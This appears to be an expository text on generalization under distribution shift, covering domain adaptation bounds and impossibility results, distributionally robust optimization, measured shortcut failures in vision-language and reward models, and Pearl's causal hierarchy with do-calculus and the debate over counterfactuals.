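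The background and shape rules from the cows and camels example illustrate the bound. The background rule is wrong on 5% of photographs under $P$ and 95% under $Q$, and the shape rule is wrong on 10% under both. If their mistakes are independent, the rules disagree on 14% of photographs under $P$ and 86% under $Q$, so the second term is 72 points. The shape rule has the lowest joint error, 20%. The bound for the background rule is $5 + 72 + 20 = 97\%$, close to its actual risk of 95%. The bound for the shape rule is 102%, although its actual risk is 10%.

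The bound adds the same 92 points to both rules, because neither the divergence nor $\lambda$ depends on $f$. Minimizing the bound therefore selects the rule with the lower training risk, which is the background rule.

### Why the last term needs labels

Computing $\lambda$ requires $R_Q(h)$, the error of a rule on new cases, which nobody can measure without labels for those cases. In the example, a researcher with unlabelled photographs from $Q$ would see that the two rules now disagree on 86% of them. But the rules would also disagree on 86% if the background rule were still wrong on only 5% and the shape rule had become wrong on 90%. The unlabelled evidence is the same in both cases, although the better rule differs. People reject the second possibility because they know from outside the data that cows have the same shape on a beach.

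Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by learning features whose distribution is the same under $P$ and $Q$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this can fail. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. New inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from 3/2 up. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect on both, so $\lambda = 0$.

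Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every new one spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence is then zero, but inputs at the same position have opposite labels in the two sets. Any rule that is right on one is wrong on the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The transformation has removed the divergence term from the bound but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, an increase we cannot detect from unlabelled data.

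Differences in label proportions are also a problem. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 50% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier based on them must label the same share of patients as ill at each. The classifier's error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 40%, whatever that share is. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label proportions differ, methods that align the features and minimize the training error are "fundamentally flawed".

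### Impossibility results

A better algorithm cannot get around these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: the divergence is small, $\lambda$ is small, and the shift is a covariate shift. The first two together are sufficient, by the bound above. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not sufficient.

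Their simplest example places the inputs at closely spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. A rule that uses a single threshold can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no point occurs in both sets, so none changes its label. But a learner trained only on zeros will naturally predict 0 for every new input and be wrong on all of them.

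The general proof compares two possible worlds with the same training data and the same unlabelled new inputs, but opposite labels on those inputs. Any predictor's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. So for every algorithm and sample size, there is a world in which, at least half the time, the algorithm returns a predictor with an error rate of 50% or more.

The same paper shows that reweighting can help or harm given the same training data and unlabelled new inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Each candidate rule outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. ERM sets the threshold at 0.7, since this misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. If all new inputs lie above 0.9 and keep their label of 1, this rule is always wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and is always right.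 If the new inputs have label 0 instead, ERM is always right and reweighting is always wrong. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but this can't be detected from unlabelled inputs.

Stronger assumptions don't necessarily make the problem practical. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift, a close relationship between the two distributions, and a small set of rules containing one that makes no errors under $Q$. Even then, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. They also found settings in which most of them can be unlabelled examples from $Q$, which are often much cheaper to collect.

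A few labels from $Q$ help far more. With 100 labelled photographs, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound place the measured errors of both the background and shape rules within 15 points of their true values, with 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 95% one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analysed learners that minimize a weighted combination of the errors on a small sample from the new distribution and a large sample from the old one. When they tested this on sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than using either sample alone or counting all examples equally.

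### Preparing for the worst case

Sometimes nobody has data from $Q$ in advance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the unknown $Q$ with a set $\mathcal{N}$ of distributions that might occur, and picks the rule whose worst risk over the set is lowest:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{N}} \; R_Q(f).$$

A common choice for $\mathcal{N}$ is a ball containing every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. If the new distribution is in the ball, its risk is by definition guaranteed to be no higher than the highest risk in the ball. Which distributions the ball contains depends on the measure of distance. Christiansen and colleagues note that some measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, only allow distributions on inputs that already occur in training. For example, photographs that are rare in training may be common in the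 new distribution, but it cannot include new photographs. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, also allows inputs that training did not include.

The analyst must also choose $\rho$. If it is too small, the actual test distribution may fall outside the ball. If it is large enough for the ball to include a copy of the training distribution with every label reversed, every rule has a worst-case risk of at least 50%, because its risks on the original and the copy add up to 100%.

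Group DRO uses known groups, such as hospitals or combinations of animal and background, instead of a ball of distributions. It minimizes the largest of the group risks $R_g(f)$. The risk on any mixture of these groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one. This guarantee does not cover a new group.

In the earlier two-country example, the first country supplied 95% of the photographs. ERM chose the background rule, which was wrong on 9.5% of the pooled photographs but on 95% of those from the second country. Group DRO would choose the shape rule, which is wrong on 10% of the photographs from each country. This would lower average accuracy by half a percentage point. If the first country supplied 99% of the photographs, the background rule's average error would be 5.9%, and choosing the shape rule would lower average accuracy by 4.1 points. Group DRO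 usually lowers average accuracy somewhat, because ERM already picks the rule with the lowest average error on the training sample.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO alone fails on large neural networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Its poor performance on some groups appears only on new cases. Combining group DRO with a stronger penalty on large weights, or with stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy remained high.

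### Measured failures

The bounds above describe what could happen, and experiments show how often models rely on shortcuts. The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues was an early example. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites another from 2018, in which models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays might rely on metal tokens in the image instead of signs of disease.

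Yang and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images and learn from very large and varied data, have the same weakness. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

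For each remaining question, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate with the feature present. They then tested 15 models on the 124 questions that were left. The table gives results for four models that were not used to select the questions.

| Model | Ordinary benchmark questions | Generated images with the misleading feature |
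|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 82.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.2% | 38.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

On the 124 original photographs, every model did worse than random guessing. The questions were included because GPT-4o had failed them, which makes this result less informative. The generated images are a fairer test, though part of the gap in the table may come from comparing generated images with real ones. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

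The weakness was partly correctable. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the generated images from 43% to 58%. Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the correlations. Its accuracy on original photographs with other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, evidently because the shortcuts had been helping it on ordinary questions.

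A similar problem affects reward models, which score a model's answers so that training can favour the answers people prefer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied multimodal reward models, which judge answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out data from the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

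When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, removing the images from both stages lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone was nearly enough to identify the preferred answer. In one dataset, the bad answers were good ones with false details inserted, and models could learn to spot the insertions without checking them against the image. The model trained on that dataset scored 100% on its own test data but 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than random guessing.

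Li and colleagues then gave more weight during training to examples that a text-only model got wrong. Accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5%. Like importance weighting, this method reweights the training data, but it requires knowing which shortcut to look for rather than knowing $Q$.

Researchers can test learned world models while controlling exactly what changes. A world model predicts how a scene will respond to an action, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues tested three world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent must push a block into position. They changed the appearance of one object at a time and measured how often the plans succeeded.

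| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

The same models reached 94%, 78% and 92% in a separate test under standard conditions, so the figures in the table should only be compared with each other. Changing the canvas colour does not affect how the block moves, yet it eliminated most of LeWM's and PLDM's successes. Changing the agent's shape, which could affect how it pushes the block, made no real difference to PLDM's results.

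### Distance and other ways to describe a shift

The size of a shift in the inputs is an unreliable guide to how much harm it will do. Recolouring the canvas alters most of the pixels in every image, so the new distribution is far from the old one by a pixel-based measure, and a small radius $\rho$ might exclude this harmless change. In the example with odd and even points, the inputs barely move but every label is reversed. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee a low test error if $\lambda$ is large.

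Importance weighting relies on $P(Y \mid X)$ staying the same, the domain adaptation bound on a rule that works for both distributions, and DRO on the test distribution belonging to a chosen set. Such assumptions can be stated in terms of closeness between distributions, but Christiansen and colleagues instead describe a shift as an intervention on the process that generates the data. Some models then have guarantees even for distributions far from the training data by any common measure, provided that the rest of the process stays the same.

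## What do Pearl's three levels add to a probability distribution?

Describing a distribution shift as an intervention requires a model of the process that produces the data, because a joint distribution alone does not determine what an intervention would do. Pearl sorts the questions we can ask about such a process into three levels:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | What does seeing one variable tell us about another? | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? |
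| 2. Intervention | What would happen if someone set a variable from outside? | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
| 3. Counterfactual | What would have happened to the same case had something been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The examples come from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), which defines each level as a calculation on a structural causal model.

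### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of observed variables, unobserved noise variables with a probability distribution $P(U)$, and one equation for each observed variable:

$$V_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of $V_i$, also called its parents, and $U_i$ for the noise that affects it. The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. Each equation, together with its noise, is a mechanism. The usual theory assumes that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, so we can evaluate the equations in order.

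The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A dashed, two-headed arrow between two variables represents a hidden confounder, meaning that their equations share noise. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not the form of the equations. A missing arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out a direct effect.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a medical example with three observed variables: a drug $X$, survival $Y$ and hypertension $Z$ (high blood pressure). A value of 1 means that the patient received the drug, survived or has hypertension. There are four independent noise variables, each equal to 0 or 1. $U_r = 1$ means that the patient has a natural resistance to the disease, which is true of 25% of patients. The others, $U_z$, $U_x$ and $U_y$, equal 1 with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 70%. The mechanisms are as follows:

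- **Hypertension:** $Z = 1$ if $U_r = 1$ and $U_z = 1$. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and 95% of them do.
- **Treatment:** $X = Z$ if $U_x = 1$, and $X = 1 - Z$ otherwise. Doctors therefore give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest.
- **Survival:** With the drug, $Y = U_r$, so resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, $Y = 1$ if $U_y = U_r$, so 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

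The graph has arrows from $Z$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $Y$. It also has a dashed arrow between $Z$ and $Y$, because resistance affects both.

To answer a level-1 question, we evaluate the equations for every combination of noise values and add up the probabilities of the combinations that match the observation. In a population of 10,000 patients, this gives:

| | Resistant | Not resistant | Survivors | Survival rate |
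|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2,150 | 750 | 2,150 | 74% |
| Untreated | 350 | 6,750 | 2,270 | 32% |

Anyone who sees only the survival rates may well conclude that the drug saves lives.

### Intervention: replacing an equation

The operation $do(x)$ replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. Evaluating the new equations gives $P(Y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of $Y$ under the intervention. The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among only the cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$.

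Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to distinguish observing a value from setting it. If we observe a sum of 2, both dice show 1, so their difference is certainly 0. But if someone reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that their difference is 0 remains 1/6.

In the drug example, if a health official gives everyone the drug, only the 2,500 resistant patients survive, or 25%. If no one receives it, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others survive, or 40%. Treating everyone therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points compared with treating no one, although the survival rate in the original records was 42 points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones.

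The sign reverses because of how the doctors choose whom to treat. They give the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, all of whom are resistant. As a result, 74% of treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of untreated ones, and a comparison of the two groups is largely a comparison of resistant patients with the rest. The drug itself raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70% to 100%, but lowers that of the others from 30% to zero. Since three quarters of the population are not resistant, its average effect is

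$$0.25 \times 30 - 0.75 \times 30 = -15 \text{ points}.$$

The doctors' policy is still good, because 4,420 of the 10,000 patients survive under it, more than would if everyone or no one received the drug. Hypertension helps the doctors find the patients who can benefit, and this selection produces the misleading correlation.

A randomized trial physically carries out the intervention. Assigning the drug by coin toss replaces the doctors' mechanism with one unrelated to resistance, so researchers can answer the level-2 question directly from the trial's results.

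### Counterfactuals: the same patient under different treatment

Some questions concern a case whose outcome we already know. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a $10,000 prize for predicting a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. Before the toss, either guess had the same chance of winning, so intervening on the guess has no effect on that chance. But since you guessed heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and a guess of tails would have won you the prize.

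Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, which Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, describe as follows:

1. **Abduction:** use what happened in this case to infer its noise values.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for the variable in question, as in an intervention.
3. **Prediction:** evaluate the new equations with the inferred noise.

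Consider a patient who did not receive the drug and died. Would the drug have saved this patient? Of the 7,100 untreated patients, 4,830 died, and 105 of these were resistant, so abduction gives a 2.2% probability that this patient was resistant. The action step sets $X = 1$. Treated patients survive only if they are resistant, so the predicted probability that this patient would have survived is also 2.2%. Without the abduction step, we would have used the population figure of 25%.

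The same procedure applies to untreated patients who survived. Only 245 of these 2,270 patients were resistant, so 89% of them would have died if they had received the drug.

The intervention calculations separately covered treating everyone and treating no one. To answer a counterfactual question, we also need to know how the two outcomes are related in the same patient. Wu and Wang illustrate the difference with two groups of patients. In both, 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it.

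| | Treatment saves | Treatment kills | Survive either way | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A randomized trial would give the same result in both groups, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. Wu and Wang also point out that the three-step procedure requires a known model and a way to infer its noise. These requirements often limit its use.

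### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

All the answers above came from known equations. Researchers usually have only data, and many different models can produce the same data.

Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a treatment $X$, recovery $Y$ and two fair coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$. In model A, $X = U_1$ and $Y = U_2$, so the treatment has no effect. In model B, patients receive the treatment only if the two coins match. If $U_1 = 1$, they recover with or without the treatment. If $U_1 = 0$, they recover only if $U_2 = 1$ and they receive the treatment.

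| $U_1, U_2$ | Model A: $X, Y$ | Model B: $X, Y$ | Model B: $Y$ if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ occurs a quarter of the time, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. But if everyone received the treatment, half of the patients would recover in model A and three quarters in model B. In model B, the patients whom the treatment would cure normally never receive it, so their response to it never appears in the data.

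A trial would distinguish these two models, but trial results don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. In model C, $X = U_1$ again, but $Y = U_2$ for treated patients and $Y = 1 - U_2$ for untreated ones. Half of the patients recover whether everyone or no one is treated, as in model A. But a treated patient who did not recover would have recovered without the treatment in model C, and would not have in model A.

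The Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that such ambiguity is normal. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. They prove that the set of structural causal models in which any level collapses has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models would have zero probability of a collapse. Data at one level therefore almost never determine all the answers at a higher level. The theorem concerns exact distributions, so the problem would remain with unlimited data.

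Level 2 never collapses to level 1. If the observed variables depend on one another, we can always build a second model with the same joint distribution in which one hidden variable determines them all and intervening on one has no effect on the others.

In special cases, the experimental results at level 2 settle every counterfactual at level 3. This happens, for example, if $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ always equals $X$. In typical models, however, one can change how a small fraction of cases would respond without changing the result of any experiment. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that for some models with $n$ yes-or-no variables, specifying the answers at a higher level takes a number of extra bits proportional to $n^2$, even when all the lower-level answers are known.

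### Back-door adjustment

To answer a question at a higher level than the data, researchers need assumptions about the model. A graph is often enough, without the exact equations.

A back-door path between $X$ and $Y$ is a path that begins with an arrow into $X$. Such a path can create a correlation even if $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Suppose a researcher knows the graph and has the patients' records, including hypertension, but can't observe resistance. The only back-door path from the drug to survival goes through hypertension and then resistance. Comparing patients with the same hypertension status blocks this path, because resistance affects who receives the drug only through hypertension.

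In general, a set of variables $Z$ satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of $X$. The effect of the intervention is then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

Everything on the right is a level-1 quantity. The drug records give:

| | Share of patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
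| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.64% | 30.66% |

The adjusted survival rates are therefore

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 = 0.25,$$

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0)) = 0.2375 \times 0.70 + 0.7625 \times 0.3066 = 0.40.$$

These match the results of replacing the equation, although the calculation used neither the equations nor anyone's resistance. The unadjusted survival rate of 74% is an average of the same two figures for treated patients, 100% and 1.64%, but it weights hypertension by its share among treated patients (74%) instead of its share in the whole population (24%).

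We can't tell from the records whether this adjustment is correct. Suppose instead that doctors had assigned the drug by lottery and that the drug caused hypertension. A model like this can produce the same joint distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Adjusting for hypertension would then be a mistake, because it would be an effect of the drug, and the unadjusted rates of 74% and 32% would be the right answer. From the same records, we would conclude that the drug is harmful under one graph and life-saving under the other. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) connects this dependence on assumptions with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out".

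### The do-calculus

Back-door adjustment is one consequence of a more general set of rules. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Depending on the graph, they allow a researcher to:

- add or remove an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome,
- exchange an intervention on a variable for an observation of it, or
- add or remove an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

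The aim is to reach an expression with no $do$ in it, which ordinary data can answer. For the drug, we start by splitting the effect according to hypertension:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z \mid do(x)).$$

The drug does not affect hypertension, so we can remove the intervention from the last factor, which becomes $P(z)$. Among patients with the same hypertension status, no back-door path remains open, so we can replace $do(x)$ with $x$ in the other factor, which gives the adjustment formula.

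The rules sometimes work even when a hidden confounder affects both treatment and outcome. Suppose a drug affects survival only by changing the level $Z$ of some substance in the blood, and the hidden confounder does not affect $Z$ directly. We can then estimate the drug's effect on $Z$ directly from the records, estimate the effect of $Z$ on survival by adjusting for the drug, and combine the two:

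$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid z, x')\,P(x').$$

This is the front-door formula. Without an intermediate variable like $Z$, the graph may not be enough to determine the effect from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models in which $X$ affects $Y$ and a hidden confounder affects both. The models have the same graph and the same joint distribution, but $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$ is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. The effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions do not determine a unique value.

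The do-calculus is complete for these problems, meaning that if a graph and the available observations and experiments determine an effect, some sequence of the three rules will derive it. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives algorithms for calculating the effects of interventions from observational data, and counterfactual probabilities from experiments, wherever this is possible.

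### Does the theorem imply that ordinary predictors fail under shift?

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns which questions we can answer from data without further assumptions. It does not imply that a predictor trained on level-1 data must fail when the distribution changes.

In the drug example, suppose two models learn to predict the probability of survival from the hospital's records by empirical risk minimization. One uses only treatment as input, and the other also uses hypertension. The hospital then starts treating everyone. The model that uses only treatment predicts a 74% chance of survival for every patient, but only 25% survive. The other model predicts 100% for patients with hypertension and 1.64% for the rest, and both predictions remain correct. For this model, the new policy is only a covariate shift, because it changes the mix of inputs but not $P(Y \mid X, Z)$.

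The successful model uses hypertension as an input, although hypertension does not affect survival here. It would fail under a different intervention. Suppose the hospital gave every patient another medicine that eliminated hypertension. This would remove the sign of resistance but not resistance itself. Doctors following their old rule would then give the original drug to 10% of patients, whether resistant or not. The model would predict that 1.64% of these patients survive, but 25% would.

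The theorem does rule out using the records alone to establish which predictor will work under which intervention. Data from several hospitals can show whether a relationship has been stable so far, but this is still a level-1 fact. For electronic health records, *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) distinguishes the fact that a conditional distribution is the same at every site, which is about association, from the further claim that the same biological mechanism operates at every site, which belongs to level 2.

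The theorem also applies only when all the information comes from the lower level, so it leaves open what a model could learn from text that reports the results of experiments.

### Are counterfactuals meaningful?

Some statisticians accept interventions but reject counterfactuals. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objects that we can never observe what would have happened otherwise, and that our conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that we cannot test. Models A and C, for example, disagree completely about what would have happened without treatment to a treated patient who did not recover, and no trial of the treatment could show which model is right.

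In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replies that scientific laws make claims of the same kind. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been with a different current. Nobody can apply two currents at once, but physicists can still test the law. Pearl similarly interprets the claim that aspirin cured a headache as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time. Researchers can test this by following people through repeated headaches, provided the people do not change in the meantime.

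This reply works for headaches but not for the patients who died, since no one can treat them again. Yang and Bareinboim show that experiments can answer some counterfactual questions but not others. Researchers can sometimes use a procedure called counterfactual randomization to find out how people who would naturally choose one diet would do on another. But no randomized experiment can measure the share of patients who would recover if and only if they received a treatment.

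Experiments can still put limits on that share. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. At least 28% of patients must benefit to account for the difference, and at most 49% can, because everyone who benefits recovers with the treatment. The treatment therefore harms between 0% and 21%. In the drug example, the same calculation shows that the drug would save between 0% and 25% of patients and kill between 15% and 40%. The full model gives 7.5% and 22.5%.

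Dawid and Senn mainly criticize a proposal by Pearl and Scott Mueller to use the probabilities of benefit and harm when choosing treatments. They call it "dangerously misguided" because treating each patient in the way that gives the best chance of recovery already maximizes the number of recoveries. Any rule that leads to different decisions must produce fewer. In the second of Wu and Wang's groups, treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 30%. A doctor who considers each death caused by treatment twice as bad as a death from the disease would withhold treatment, and 20 more patients in every hundred would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise concludes that counterfactual criteria generally lead to more deaths when the outcome is death. Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that people who use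 counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

Dawid and Senn have a strong case about choosing treatments, at least if the aim is to save as many patients as possible. But a court deciding whether a drug caused someone's death is asking about the past, and a policy for future patients does not answer that question.

This dispute matters less for generalization, because predicting what will happen when a mechanism changes is a level-2 problem, and the two sides disagree much less about level 2. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which external data help someone choose an action. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) finds this framework compatible with causal graphs in many respects. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations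 for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) reformulates Dawid's theory so that it corresponds exactly to a type of graph based on potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each treatment.

### Are there really three levels?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes nearly the opposite objection in a 2019 review of Pearl's *The Book of Why* for Boston Review. He argues that nobody can reason about interventions without also reasoning about counterfactuals, and that Pearl's second and third levels are therefore really one. For example, if you are holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor and decide not to let go because you know it would shatter, you must also accept that it would have shattered if you had let go.

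Pearl replies in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019) that we can express interventions as counterfactuals but don't have to. A causal graph and the $do$ operator are enough to calculate average effects in a population, which researchers can check with randomized trials. But some counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular drug caused a particular person's death, cannot be written using $do$.

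The lamp is a special case in which Maudlin is right. Letting go of the lamp always breaks it, so the general rule also settles what would have happened on this occasion, just as experiments settle every counterfactual when $Y$ always equals $X$. When the outcome also depends on something unobserved, the general rule may not settle what would have happened in a particular case. Models A and C predict the same result for every experiment, but someone who knew all those results still couldn't say whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment. The same evidence therefore can't always answer both causal and counterfactual questions, though Maudlin may be right that people who think about causes inevitably think about counterfactuals too.

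## Why should a mechanism hold where a correlation breaks?

On the causal account, a predictor that uses the direct causes of its target should keep working when the environment changes. The argument has five steps:

1. Environments differ because of interventions. Moving to a new hospital or country replaces some of the mechanisms that generate the data, whether or not anyone intended the change.
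2. An intervention changes the mechanisms it acts on and leaves the rest as they were.
3. The mechanism that produces the target is not one of those that changed.
4. The distribution of the target given its direct causes is therefore the same in both environments.
5. A predictor that learned this distribution in training remains correct in the new environment.

Suppose a town wants to estimate the level of its river, $Y$, from the rainfall upstream, $X_1$, and the reading of a gauge in the water, $X_2$. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge. Arjovsky and colleagues use an abstract model with this structure:

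$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and have mean 0, so each variable measures a deviation from its average. In training, all three noise variances are 1.

The best estimate of the river level from rainfall alone is $X_1$ itself, and this depends only on the second equation. The best estimate from the gauge alone is

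$$\frac{v_1 + v_Y}{v_1 + v_Y + v_2}\,X_2,$$

where $v_1$, $v_Y$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the three noise terms. The fraction is 2/3 in training. In a region with more variable rain, where $v_1$ is 9, it becomes 10/11, although the river and the gauge respond exactly as before. The relation between gauge and river depends on all three mechanisms, so a change in any of them can break it. The relation between rainfall and river depends on only one.

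This makes the causal relation less likely to change, but it can still change. Step 3 fails, for example, when doctors lower the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, because that changes how the target is determined. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call invariance in the new environment a strong assumption that nobody can test on the training data.

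Step 5 has a gap too. A model trained in light rain may learn the right relationship for light rain and still predict badly in a storm. Christiansen and colleagues show that guaranteeing generalization when interventions push the inputs outside their training range requires a further assumption about the shape of the function, such as that it continues in a straight line.

### Independent mechanisms

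Step 2 is true by definition for the $do$ operation, but it is a factual question whether real changes affect one mechanism at a time. The usual reason for expecting this is the principle of independent mechanisms. If the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

According to the principle, these factors contain no information about one another, and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in another. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) quotes a description of them as "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

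Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) state the principle for a single cause $C$ and effect $E$: $P(E \mid C)$ contains no information about $P(C)$. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. The basic machinery may be the same in many species whose genomes differ, so a model that predicts splicing from a genetic sequence has some chance of working in a new species.

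The principle is less plausible when people adapt one mechanism to another. Doctors choose whom to treat partly based on how well a drug works. If the drug stopped working, they would eventually prescribe it differently, and both mechanisms would have changed.

Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish between causal learning, in which the inputs are causes of the target, and anticausal learning, in which they are effects of it. Predicting splicing from a sequence is causal. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In an anticausal problem the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, but a classifier needs

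$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)},$$

which also depends on how common each label is.

This helps explain when the standard assumptions about distribution shift are reasonable. If the inputs cause the target and only the distribution of the inputs changes, the result is covariate shift. If the target causes the inputs and only the distribution of the target changes, the result is label shift. The flu test is an example of label shift, since flu causes the positive result.

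The principle also predicts when semi-supervised learning should help. In this setting the learner has extra inputs without labels, which improve its estimate of $P(X)$. That should not help in a causal problem, because $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, but it can help in an anticausal one. For example, images of different digits tend to form clusters, which unlabelled images help to locate. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) notes that in some anticausal cases the inputs provably carry information about $P(Y \mid X)$.

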